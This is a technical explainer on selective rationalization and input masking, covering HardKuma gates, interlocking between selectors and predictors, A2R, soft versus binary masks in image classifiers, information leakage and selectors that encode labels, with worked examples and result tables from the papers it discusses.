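Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the coin flips with a random gate that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. They called it HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers strictly between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. The selector chooses these parameters for each word. The program then draws a uniform random number $u$ and computes

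$$k=\left(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a},\qquad t=l+(r-l)k,\qquad h=\min(1,\max(0,t))$$

The middle step stretches $k$ to the range from $l$, slightly below 0, to $r$, slightly above 1. The last step clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

For example, take $a=b=0.5$, $l=-0.1$ and $r=1.1$. A draw of $u=0.1$ gives $k=0.036$, which stretches to −0.057 and clips to a gate of exactly 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives exactly 1. The probabilities of the exact values have simple formulas:

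$$P(h=0)=1-\left(1-\left(\tfrac{-l}{r-l}\right)^a\right)^b,\qquad P(h=1)=\left(1-\left(\tfrac{1-l}{r-l}\right)^a\right)^b$$

Here they are 0.157 and 0.206, which leaves a probability of 0.637 for a gate in between.

Ordinary gradient descent can train the selector because $h$ changes smoothly with $a$ and $b$ except at the clipping points. The expected number of words with a nonzero gate is the sum of $1-P(h=0)$ over all words, so the designer can also train towards a chosen length. Selecting about the same amount of text as before, Bastings and colleagues reached a precision of 98.1 per cent for appearance, 96.8 for smell and 89.8 for palate. On film-review sentences with five possible labels, their classifier scored 45.84 per cent using about 40 per cent of the words, compared with 42.22 per cent for coin flips and 47.4 for the full text.

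However, HardKuma does not always give a strict mask. After training, the program uses the most probable of three outcomes for each word's gate: 0, 1 or in between. In the example, "in between" is most probable, so the program sets the gate to 0.53, the average of the unstretched variable. The reported rationale contains every word with a nonzero gate, so it would include this word even though the predictor receives it at about half strength.

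### How a selector and a predictor lock each other in

Whether the masks come from Bernoulli samples or clipped gates, the predictor trains only on the parts of the input that the selector keeps. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that this can leave the selector and predictor stuck on a poor selection, a problem they call interlocking.

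Suppose a beer review has one sentence about aroma and one about appearance, and the task is to predict the aroma rating from a single sentence. If the selector happens to start by choosing the appearance sentence, the predictor learns to predict the rating from that sentence as well as it can. It never learns to use aroma sentences, so it makes large errors whenever the selector chooses one. These errors push the selector back to the appearance sentence, which trains the predictor further on it.

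Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a table of invented payoffs, shown here as losses:

| | Predictor trained on aroma | Predictor trained on appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks aroma | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks appearance | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1. But once the selector and predictor have reached a loss of 2, neither can lower it by changing alone. Changing only the selector would raise the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor would raise it to 20.

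We can use the same table for a selector that chooses at random. Let $p$ be the probability of picking the aroma sentence. The expected loss is $20-19p$ with the predictor trained on aroma and $2+8p$ with the other. If we always use the better predictor for a given $p$, the loss starts at 2 when $p=0$, rises to 7.33 at $p=2/3$ and falls to 1 at $p=1$. A selector that picks the right sentence 60 per cent of the time would still reduce its loss by picking the wrong one more often.

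### Concave for masks, convex for attention

Yu and colleagues prove that the loss always has this general shape. Once the predictor has adapted as well as it can to the selector, the remaining loss is concave in the selection probabilities. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses on the two sentences, so it is a straight line in $p$. Adapting the predictor means moving to the lowest line at each value of $p$, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines can only bend downwards.

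A concave loss curve can trap the selector but does not always do so. If a single predictor could achieve a loss of 1 on aroma sentences and 2 on appearance sentences, the curve would be the straight line $2-p$, which is still concave but leads the selector to the right sentence from any starting point. The trap appears when the predictor does badly on sentences it has rarely been trained on.

For soft attention, the predictor receives both sentences, scaled by weights that sum to one. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is then convex in the weights, so it has no separate valleys to get stuck in, under three conditions:

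- For every fixed predictor, the loss curves upwards in the weights at least as strongly as a parabola with constant $\mu$.
- Keeping a predictor trained for other weights, instead of adapting it, costs at most $l/2$ times the mean squared distance between the two sets of weights.
- The constant $\mu$ is at least as large as $l$.

The upward curvature of the loss must be greater than the downward curvature that comes from adapting the predictor. These conditions are hard to meet. For example, if two sentences have identical vectors, moving weight between them may change nothing, in which case the loss has no curvature in that direction.

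In an appendix to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues accept that some of the conditions may be impossible to verify in practice, so they prove convexity for a special case. In this case, no two vectors in the vocabulary point in the same direction, and the predictor is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. But convexity gives the selector little guidance here. Suppose every review gets the same two weights and the predictor receives the scaled sentences side by side. A fully flexible predictor can undo the scaling, so it does equally well whether the aroma sentence has 1 per cent of the weight or 99 per cent. The loss is the same for any weight strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, so the weights don't indicate which sentence is better.

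### Averaging before the predictor and after it

If the two predictors have the same structure and parameters, their losses agree when one sentence has all the weight, because both predictors then receive that sentence alone. The losses differ when the weight is spread over several sentences, because attention averages the sentences before the predictor processes them, while random selection averages the losses afterwards.

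For example, suppose the correct label is positive and a logistic predictor computes its probability by applying the sigmoid function to a score. One sentence alone gives a score of +3, and the other gives −3. With equal weights, attention produces a score of 0, a probability of one half and a log loss of $\ln 2=0.693$. Selecting one sentence at random produces a loss of 0.049 half the time and 3.049 the other half, for an average of 1.549.

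| Weight on the positive sentence | Loss with soft attention | Expected loss with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.049 | 3.049 |
| 0.25 | 1.701 | 2.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.549 |
| 0.75 | 0.201 | 0.799 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

Singh and Buckley's reading of attention as an average over random draws is correct for the pooled score, since the soft score and the average score over draws are both 0. It fails for the loss, because the loss is not linear in the score. At equal weights, the soft model's prediction is uncertain, while the hard model's is confident and either right or wrong. A low loss with soft attention therefore doesn't show that masks drawn from the same weights would predict well.

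Soft attention may also fail to favour the more informative sentence. Two sentences usually contain more information than one, so the loss tends to be lowest when both get some weight. Yu and colleagues draw an example curve whose minimum gives more weight to the less informative sentence, but they do not explain what would produce such a curve.

This could happen, for example, if the network represents the two sentences at different scales. Suppose both sentences give noisy readings of the drinker's opinion, with independent, normally distributed errors, and the errors in the appearance sentence have twice the variance. The best prediction counts the aroma reading twice as heavily. But if the network represents the aroma reading with numbers ten times as large, the best attention weights are 1/6 for aroma and 5/6 for appearance, because 10 × 1/6 is twice 1 × 5/6. A rule that selects the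 sentence with the largest weight would then pick the appearance sentence, which is the less reliable of the two.

### Two predictors and one selector

A2R combines the two approaches so that each can compensate for the other's weakness. The selector reads the text and produces one set of soft attention weights. A soft predictor encodes the whole text and pools the resulting vectors with these weights. A hard predictor receives only the part of the text that the mask keeps. Yu and colleagues train the parts with two objectives:

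$$\text{hard predictor:}\quad L_{\text{hard}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}$$

$$\text{selector and soft predictor:}\quad L_{\text{soft}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two predictors disagree. It is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of their predicted distributions from the midpoint of those distributions. No gradient passes from the hard predictor back to the selector, so the selector learns through the soft predictor, whose gradients are much more stable. After training, the soft predictor is no longer needed, and the system predicts from the mask alone.

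The penalty raises the soft loss where the two predictors disagree and leaves it unchanged where one sentence has all the weight. In the logistic example with equal weights, the soft prediction is 50 per cent and the hard prediction is either 95 or 5 per cent. The divergence is 0.145 in both cases. With $\lambda=1$, the value Yu and colleagues use, the selector's loss rises from 0.693 to 0.838, about a sixth of the way to 1.549, the loss under random selection. They argue from a sketch of the two loss curves that a loss between them can avoid the trap and still have its minimum at the better sentence. Neither theorem establishes how large $\lambda$ must be, or whether a suitable value exists for a given task.

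The analysis also assumes that the program draws one sentence with probability equal to its attention weight. To select several features, A2R instead keeps those with the top $q$ per cent of the weights, where the user sets $q$, so the weights are no longer selection probabilities. If three sentences have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the mask keeps one, this rule always selects the first, whereas sampling would select it 40 per cent of the time. The penalty can make the two predictions agree without making the weights resemble the mask, so a user should report the mask rather than the weights.

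### Getting out of deliberate traps

To test whether A2R escapes interlocking, Yu and colleagues created interlocking in the beer reviews. They compared A2R with their own version of Lei and colleagues' method, which uses only a hard mask. The task was to predict the aroma or palate rating. The first sentence of a review is usually about appearance and almost never contains the right answer.

In the skewed setting, they trained the hard predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs before normal training. In the biased setting, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of the first sentence, and the mark matched the label 70, 75 or 80 per cent of the time. The F1 scores below, in per cent, measure the overlap between selected and annotated words.

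| Aspect and setting | F1, hard mask only | F1, A2R | First sentence selected, hard mask only | First sentence selected, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, skewed 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Aroma, skewed 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 31.2% | 35.7% |
| Aroma, skewed 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Palate, skewed 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 63.9% | 27.5% |
| Palate, skewed 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 83.1% | 58.0% |
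| Palate, skewed 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Aroma, biased 70% | 63.4 | 69.0 | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| Aroma, biased 75% | 52.3 | 60.5 | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| Aroma, biased 80% | 3.4 | 53.2 | 99.9% | 29.8% |
| Palate, biased 70% | 47.3 | 50.1 | 24.3% | 18.8% |
| Palate, biased 75% | 0.6 | 47.9 | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| Palate, biased 80% | 0.6 | 43.5 | 100.0% | 29.6% |

A2R did much better in most of the settings where the hard-only system collapsed, but it still chose the first sentence in 30 per cent of reviews when the punctuation matched the label 80 per cent of the time.

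These failures barely showed in the accuracy figures, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to suspect the rationales. With the 80 per cent bias on aroma, the hard-only system predicted 83.3 per cent of labels correctly and A2R 85.8 per cent, although one of them almost always selected the wrong sentence.

The failure on palate after 20 epochs of skewed training is a problem for the theory. Yu and colleagues repeated that experiment with $\lambda=0$, which trains the selector on soft attention alone and in theory does not cause interlocking. The selector still failed, with an F1 of 2.2 and the first sentence selected 97.3 per cent of the time. They suggest that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to recover. The two predictors share an encoder, so the skewed training affected the soft one as well. The convexity theorem applies to a predictor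 that has fully adapted to the current weights, and does not cover how long a badly trained one takes to adapt.

### Ordinary reviews and later tests

On unmodified beer reviews, A2R's advantage was largest for the aspects where Yu and colleagues had seen signs of interlocking. Early in training on aroma or palate, the hard-only system chose sentences about the beer overall in more than 20 per cent of reviews. It showed no such pattern for appearance. The table gives F1 scores in per cent:

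| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask only | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 | 24.1 |
| HardKuma | 71.5 | 68.1 | 46.7 | 27.0 |
| A2R | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 34.9 |

On the film reviews, which average 775 words, both A2R and the hard-only system selected words instead of whole sentences. Such results also depend heavily on the set-up. HardKuma's palate score had a precision of 45.4 per cent and a recall of 73.0 per cent, whereas Bastings and colleagues had reported a precision of 89.8 per cent on a shorter selection.

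Yu and colleagues also tried starting with $\lambda=0$ and raising it to 1 over ten epochs. If soft attention avoids the trap, this schedule should let it reach a good region before the penalty ties it to the mask. The results were slightly worse in almost every setting. A2R worked reasonably well with any fixed $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 2.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained a less favourable result in *FR*, which proposes a competing method. They rebuilt A2R to select words instead of sentences and tested it on beer and hotel reviews:

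| Method (F1, per cent) | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask only | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| A2R | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |

A2R beat the hard-only system on four aspects and lost on two, by 8.1 points for palate and 4.0 for hotel location. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, so this result doesn't prove that A2R fails with words. But this is the only one of these comparisons run by people who did not design A2R, and the theorems do not cover selecting several words.

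FR's selector and predictor share one encoder, so the predictor benefits from what the encoder learns by reading full texts. After 20 epochs of skewed training, FR reached an F1 of 52.9 on palate, compared with 0.6 for A2R. Liu and colleagues also found that the plain hard-only method improved, without any soft attention, when its predictor learned at about a fifth of the selector's speed. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' account of the problem, because a slower predictor adapts less to a bad selection before the selector changes it.

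Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that soft attention only mitigates interlocking, because the selector and predictor still train together. They generate many selectors, train a new predictor for each while keeping the selector fixed, and recombine the selectors that do best. On artificial strings with a known three-letter pattern, this gave an F1 of 76.0, against 50.2 for a recent method guided by soft attention and 65.7 for the best of the other methods. Each run took about 36 minutes instead of eight.

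Ruggeri and Signorelli excluded the beer and hotel reviews from their tests, citing overlap between the training and test data, small test sets, and a single annotator per text. These criticisms apply to much of the evidence for A2R and its rivals, including differences of a few points in the tables above. They much less easily explain the difference between 3.4 and 53.2 in a test designed to mislead the model.

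The underlying design is still in use. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) draws soft Gumbel-softmax samples, turns them into a binary mask and penalises masks that miss a target length. Larger models have not made training easier. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which such frameworks produced poor rationales when built on pretrained language models.

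### What a hard mask excludes

Yu and colleagues prefer hard selection because it provides what they call "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. Soft attention does not guarantee this, since a sentence with a small weight can still have a large effect.

A2R's hard predictor applies the mask to the words first and encodes only what is left, so rewriting every unselected sentence doesn't change the prediction if the mask stays the same. This guarantee is stronger than the one sparsemax gives in a text classifier whose encoder has already mixed the words.

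In practice, though, the mask may change, because the selector takes the entire review as input. Rewriting an unselected sentence can change which rationale is selected, which may in turn change the prediction. The selection can even encode the label. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a selector that picks a comma for negative reviews and a full stop for positive ones. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes such a model as in effect basing its decision on the whole document.

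Yu and colleagues' guarantee is therefore accurate for the predictor but too strong for the whole system. A doctor who receives a rationale from such a system can be sure that the predictor did not read the rest of the patient's notes, but those notes may still have made a difference.

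## Soft masks in image classifiers that let excluded information through

A2R deletes the unselected words before passing the text to its predictor. Many image classifiers use a soft mask, which multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1 and passes on the whole picture. A pixel multiplied by 0.01 looks black to a person, but the network can multiply it by 100 to recover the original value.

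Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 200, 150 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. A mask weight of 0.01 turns them into 2, 1.5 and 1, which all look black on a screen. But their ratios are unchanged, and a weight of 100 in the network's next layer restores the original values. Attention pooling is harder to undo because the predictor receives only the weighted average, whereas a mask on pixels leaves every pixel in its own place.

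Excluded information can reach the predictor in two other ways. If a network mixes information between locations before it applies the mask, even a weight of exactly zero may exclude very little. A selector that has seen the whole image can also convey information through its choice of what to keep. A binary mask removes fractional weights, and applying it to the raw image avoids the mixing, but neither step prevents the selector from encoding information in its choice.

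### Keeping or removing whole regions

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, argue that a mask must be binary because a continuous one removes no information numerically. Their method, P2P, divides each image into about 100 regions of similar pixels with an existing algorithm. A selector gives each region a probability of being included, and can also learn that certain regions belong together. During training, P2P samples a mask from the selector's output using Gumbel-softmax. After training, it keeps every region with a probability above 0.5 and blacks out the rest before the classifier receives the image.

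The expected share of the image that the mask keeps is

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_j p_j|R_j|$$

where $|R_j|$ is the number of pixels in the region and $HW$ is the number in the image. Training penalises the selector only when this share exceeds a limit, which the program sets at random between 5 and 100 per cent for each image. For a new image, P2P raises the limit in steps until the classifier is confident enough. Vandenhirtz and Vogt required 80 per cent confidence on ImageNet and 99 per cent on their other datasets. The requirement matters a good deal. On COCO-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, P2P kept 21 per cent of the image and scored 82.9 per cent at a confidence of 80 per cent. At 99 per cent, it kept 42 per cent and scored 89.5.

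They compared P2P with COMET, a method that uses a soft mask. They also tested COMET with its mask inverted, so that the classifier received the important areas dimmed and the unimportant ones bright. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

| Input to the classifier | CIFAR-10 (about 20% kept) | COCO-10 (40%) | ImageNet (50%) | ImageNet-9 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 95.79 | 89.36 | 71.22 | 94.45 |
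| P2P, binary regions | 94.45 | 89.53 | 68.70 | 94.42 |
| COMET, soft mask | 94.35 | 88.43 | 70.90 | 94.12 |
| COMET, inverted mask | 95.07 | 87.98 | 69.70 | 94.27 |
| Evenly spaced pixels | 94.56 | 86.79 | 70.66 | 93.89 |

Inverting COMET's mask never changed accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points. The clearest evidence that its classifier uses dimmed areas comes from artificial pictures with an object pasted into an unrelated scene, where only the object is a clue to the label. With the original mask, 83 per cent of the highest-rated fifth of pixels lay on the object. With the mask inverted, 28 per cent did, close to the 23 per cent expected by chance. Yet accuracy was 89.3 per cent with the original mask and 89.6 per cent with the inverted one.

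COMET's mask located the pasted object as well as P2P's did, so a soft mask can highlight the right place without limiting what information the classifier uses.

In another test, Vandenhirtz and Vogt blacked out everything except COMET's top 40 per cent of pixels on COCO-10. The classifier then repeated its original prediction only about 60 per cent of the time. Vandenhirtz and Vogt doubt that this was just because the classifier was not used to truly black areas, since blacking out the highest-rated pixels should then also have changed its predictions quickly, and it did not.

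The last row of the table shows that a binary mask can exclude very little too. Keeping every other pixel of an ImageNet photograph removes half of them, but each missing pixel looks much like its neighbours. The CIFAR-10 images are even more redundant because Vandenhirtz and Vogt enlarged them from 32 to 224 pixels across. Each original pixel became a block of 49, so keeping one pixel in five is more than enough to recover it. Learned masks can exploit the same redundancy. InfoMask, which learns a partly soft mask pixel by pixel, scored 94.69 per cent on ImageNet-9, but only 38.6 per cent of the pixels it kept lay on the object, the same as for random pixels. The figure was 69.3 per cent for P2P, which works with whole regions that are harder to reconstruct from their surroundings.

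### Filling the gaps with noise

Two methods from August 2026 keep fractional masks but make the scaling hard to undo. Both replace part of each value $x_i$ with a random one, $\hat x_i$:

$$z_i=m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\hat x_i$$

With a mask value of 0.01, multiplying $z_i$ by 100 gives $x_i+99\hat x_i$, which is almost entirely noise. If the original and replacement values have equal variance, the correlation between $z_i$ and $x_i$ is about 0.01 at this mask value and 0.55 at a mask value of 0.4.

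This protection is weaker for images, because many pixels carry the same information. If 10,000 pixels share one value and each receives independent noise, averaging them shrinks the noise a hundredfold. At a mask value of 0.01, the shared value is then about as large as the remaining noise. A 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so a network could still recover the average brightness of a large excluded area.

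*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) takes each replacement value from the same feature in a randomly chosen training example, then lists the features with mask values above 0.5. A feature with a value of 0.4 would be missing from the list even though the predictor received a good deal of information about it. Ellinson and colleagues mostly tested the method on tabular data, where they could check the lists against the features that had generated the labels. On artificial data with 11 features, the lists contained 97 to 100 per cent of the relevant features, and at most 4 per cent of the listed features were irrelevant. They tested it on images only once, with handwritten 3s and 8s, and judged the result by looking at the highlighted patches.

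Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, replace the masked-out parts of photographs with random noise that has the same average brightness and contrast as the whole image. One network generates the mask and another classifies both the masked and the full image. During training, a penalty pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1, because the first network could satisfy a simple penalty on their average by dimming the whole picture. Another penalty keeps the mask smooth, which leaves soft edges around the selected areas.

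On ImageNet, the masked predictions were 68.0 per cent accurate, against 70.2 per cent for an ordinary classifier. The gap was 8.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100, which has much smaller pictures, and between 0.6 and 2.1 points on three sets of medical scans. When Formby and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, the masked predictions were more accurate than the ordinary classifier's (60.0 against 57.2 per cent), so the masks removed at least some of the misleading background.

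Formby and colleagues claim that the highlighted regions were sufficient for the masked prediction, not that they were everything the classifier could use on the full image. That claim is reasonable because the classifier can make its prediction from the masked image alone. But the masked image contains more than the highlighted regions. Its soft edges let through some excluded detail, and the noise reveals the whole picture's brightness and contrast. The masks also left much of the picture in place, with an average value of about 0.5 in a sample of 500 ImageNet images.

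### When each part describes the whole object

Binary masks and noise control what the mask itself lets through. But if a network applies the mask to its internal features instead of the pixels, information from the excluded regions may already have spread into the features that the mask keeps. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) study this problem in vision transformers in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. These models divide an image into square patches and represent each patch with a vector. In every layer, attention updates each patch's vector with information from the others. A vector at a bird's head can therefore come to describe the wing, much as hidden states in text models carry information about other words. The title refers to the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another associated with it, such as a part for the whole.

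Aniraj and colleagues compared two places to apply a mask. In late masking, the network processes the whole image, and the program then averages the vectors under the mask. In early masking, each part of the object gets its own summary vector, which can attend only to patches in that part throughout the network. The masks are binary in both cases, so fractional weights cannot explain any difference between the two methods.

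They used photographs of birds and faces labelled with local attributes, such as the colour of a wing or whether a person is smiling. For each part, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict all the attributes from that part's vector. They took the average precision for the part's own attributes and subtracted the other parts' precision on the same attributes. This difference, the part specificity, is zero if a head vector predicts wing colour as well as a wing vector does.

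| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| Average of all seven networks tested both ways | 0.027 | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.260 |

A bird's head and wing often have similar colours, so low specificity alone does not prove leakage. Early masking serves as a comparison, because any specificity it fails to restore probably reflects real correlations between the parts. Aniraj and colleagues describe the early scores as about three times the late ones for birds and ten times for faces, but the averages in the table give ratios closer to two and seven. Early and late masking also use different kinds of summary vector, though this seems unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference in scores.

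On chest X-rays, where a disease can appear in different places, the score was how often the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had outlined. For RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, the score rose from 0.53 with late masking to 0.62 with early masking. The score for pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around a lung) rose from 0.40 to 0.90. But all the pneumothorax scores in the study are multiples of 0.1, so they may come from only about ten images.

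### Soft, hard and straight-through masks

The tests above used masks from an existing method. Aniraj and colleagues next asked whether early masking would help a network learn better masks. Their one-stage design passes the image through a frozen vision transformer, assigns the patches to parts, averages the vectors for each part and predicts the attributes. Here, the weights at each patch sum to one across the parts and the background.

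The two-stage design adds another transformer, which starts again from the image and processes each part separately. Both stages train together, and they tried three ways of passing the masks between them. Soft masks use the weights directly, so patches outside a part still contribute a little. Hard masks assign each patch to the part with the largest weight. The straight-through version uses hard masks to compute the output and soft masks to compute the gradient:

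$$H=\mathrm{SG}(H_{\text{hard}})+H_{\text{soft}}-\mathrm{SG}(H_{\text{soft}})$$

SG means that the training program treats a quantity as a constant when it computes the gradient. The two soft terms cancel in the output and leave the hard result, but only the middle term has a gradient.

The table below gives averages over three runs. Part quality measures how closely the discovered parts match annotated points on the bird or face, where 100 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance.

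| Design | Part quality, birds | Part quality, faces | Specificity, birds | Specificity, faces | Overlap with radiologists' outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 50.3 | 49.5 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, soft | 42.0 | 69.4 | 0.046 | 0.167 | 0.28 |
| Two stages, hard | 71.0 | 80.3 | 0.052 | 0.163 | 0.56 |
| Two stages, straight-through | 73.9 | 97.5 | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.76 |

Straight-through masks gave the best parts on every dataset. Soft masks did worse than the one-stage design on birds and much worse on X-rays. Hard masks improved the parts on birds and faces but not the overlap on X-rays, so isolating the parts was not enough there.

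Aniraj and colleagues explain that soft and hard masks can both settle on too small a region. A network with a soft mask can highlight a small, informative patch and use information leaking from the rest of the image, so training does little to enlarge the mask. Hard masks prevent this leakage, but the gradient passes only through the patches already selected, so training can show that a selected patch is unhelpful but not that an unselected one would help. The straight-through version computes its gradient as if every patch contributed, so the gradient can indicate that adding a patch would improve the prediction.

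On X-rays, the one-stage, soft and hard versions often concentrated on the left lung and ignored the right, while the straight-through version found parts covering both. This observation comes from inspecting the pictures, but it fits the scores. Any overlap with the radiologists' outline counts, however small, and larger masks overlap more easily, so some of the increase from 0.58 to 0.76 may come from mask size alone.

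The soft masks' score of 0.28 does not prove, as Aniraj and colleagues claim, that even a minimal gradient across the boundaries between parts makes the network exploit leakage. The straight-through version has such a gradient too, and it performed best. The soft version differs in that excluded patches contribute to its output. On faces, its specificity was as high as the straight-through version's, so the harm there appeared in the shape of the parts and not in the leakage score.

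Strict isolation reduced accuracy. Average precision on faces fell from 72.0 per cent in the one-stage design to 63.5 per cent with the isolated parts alone, though on birds it fell only from 34.7 to 34.2. On X-rays, the ranking score (100 is perfect and 50 is guessing) fell from 87.6 to 81.0. Adding the two stages' predictions raised the results to 73.9, 36.3 and 88.4, all better than the one-stage design. The two-stage model processed fewer than half as many images per second as the one-stage design.

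The combined predictions lose the guarantee, however, because they include the first stage, where the features are already mixed. Aniraj and colleagues present their X-ray model as both more accurate and guaranteed to use the correct region, but the higher accuracy comes from the combined predictions. The guarantee for the isolated parts is only that each part's vector depends on the pixels under its mask, given the mask. It doesn't ensure that the mask covers the diseased tissue.

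### A message in the selection

A binary mask on the raw pixels can still encode the class in its choice of pixels. In Jethani and colleagues' one-pixel experiment with L2X, the predictor could identify the digit from the position of the selected pixel. A selector can encode one bit in each region by keeping or dropping it, so ten of P2P's 100 or so regions could in principle identify any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

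According to Ellinson and colleagues, Jethani and colleagues proved that such codes are possible in two settings. In the first, there are no more classes than features, so the selector can assign a different feature to each class. In the second, the labels come from a decision tree whose branches use different features, as in the switch dataset used to test L2X.

Ellinson and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a café's profit depends on the temperature only through whether the day is warm or cold. If the selector leaves out the temperature on every warm day, the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means "warm". The predictions are just as good with one fewer feature selected on those days, so a penalty on the number of selected features favours this scheme over always selecting the temperature. If 70 per cent of days are warm, the selector can leave out the temperature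 on 70 per cent of days even though it always matters.

They tested this with artificial data in which a switch feature was equally likely to be positive or negative, so a code could hide it half the time. INVASE, which trains its selector and predictor together and fills gaps with zeros, listed the switch in about 51 per cent of cases, and L2X listed it in about 58 per cent. Hide&Seek's median was 100 per cent, and its average stayed above 99 per cent even when the features were strongly correlated. Hide&Seek did worse on similar tasks that Ellinson and colleagues built from real credit-card records, where 28 to 39 per cent of the features it listed were irrelevant.

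Random replacements make a code harder to read because the missing features no longer appear as obvious blanks. Ellinson and colleagues claim that leakage would be impossible in an ideal version with binary masks, where each replacement is drawn from the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones. They argue that the predictor's inputs would then have the same distribution as real data. But their proof treats the set of kept features as fixed, whereas a selector's choice of features depends on the data.

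Suppose, for example, that a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the selector keeps it only when it is 1. Each dropped 0 is replaced by a random 0 or 1. The predictor then receives a 1 in 75 per cent of cases instead of 50, so its inputs no longer look like real data. Whenever it receives a 0, the original value must have been 0, even though the selector dropped the feature. The selector can therefore still encode the original value in its choice of what to drop, though less reliably than with a fixed blank, which would reveal the value every time.

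Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor first, on randomly masked inputs, and then freezes it while the selector learns, so the predictor cannot learn a code. In Ellinson and colleagues' switch test, REAL-X listed the switch every time. But one predictor then has to handle every possible selection. Ellinson and colleagues argue that this is difficult when there are many features, and that accuracy falls when the selector keeps far fewer features than the random masks did. In Vandenhirtz and Vogt's tests, REAL-X was 4.0 to 5.6 points less accurate than P2P on three datasets and 0.4 points more accurate on ImageNet. They suggest that its frozen classifier could not adapt to the structured masks the selector produced.

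That may be right, but accuracy alone can't show it. P2P trains its selector and classifier together, so a code in the shape of the mask could account for some of its advantage. P2P's masks usually fell on the object, so an arbitrary code is unlikely to be its main source of accuracy, but one could still exist alongside real evidence. Vandenhirtz and Vogt's faithfulness tests would not reveal it, because restoring the selected pixels also restores the mask's shape. Aniraj and colleagues' specificity score could also miss such a code. If the shape of the wing mask signalled the wing's colour, the wing would appear to predict its own attributes well.

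Another solution is to restrict the selector's input. Vandenhirtz and Vogt describe a 2024 method by Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand in which the selector works step by step and receives only the features it has already selected. Its choices can then depend only on values that the predictor also receives, so the selection itself adds no information.

### Testing for each kind of leak

A developer can look for the first two problems by replacing the excluded pixels with pixels from another image while holding the mask fixed, since the new pixels might otherwise lead the selector to choose a different region. If the prediction changes, it still depends on the excluded area. The developer can then set all the small mask values to exactly zero and repeat the replacement. If the prediction no longer changes, the fractional weights caused the earlier change. If it still changes, the network mixed the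 locations before it applied the mask.

A code in the selection would pass this test, since the excluded pixels have no effect once the mask is fixed. To look for a code, the developer can keep the mask and paint the selected pixels a uniform grey. If the predictor still gives the original label more often than chance, the mask's shape or position must carry information about that label. This can happen even if the selector hasn't learned an arbitrary code, because a mask that closely follows a bird's outline shows its silhouette even when every pixel inside is grey.

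## Selecting a few tiles for a frozen pathology classifier

Most of the masks described so far come from models trained together with a selector. A laboratory may instead already have a working classifier and want to know which parts of an image support its answers. This is common in pathology. A scanned microscope slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into thousands of square tiles. An encoder turns each tile into a vector, and a classifier combines the vectors into one answer for the slide, such as the type of cancer. The training data labels each slide but not its individual tiles, a setting known as multiple instance learning.

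ABMIL, a widely used classifier, pools tile vectors using softmax attention weights. Researchers often colour the slide by these weights and present the heatmap as the explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking such maps by removing or altering the highlighted tiles.

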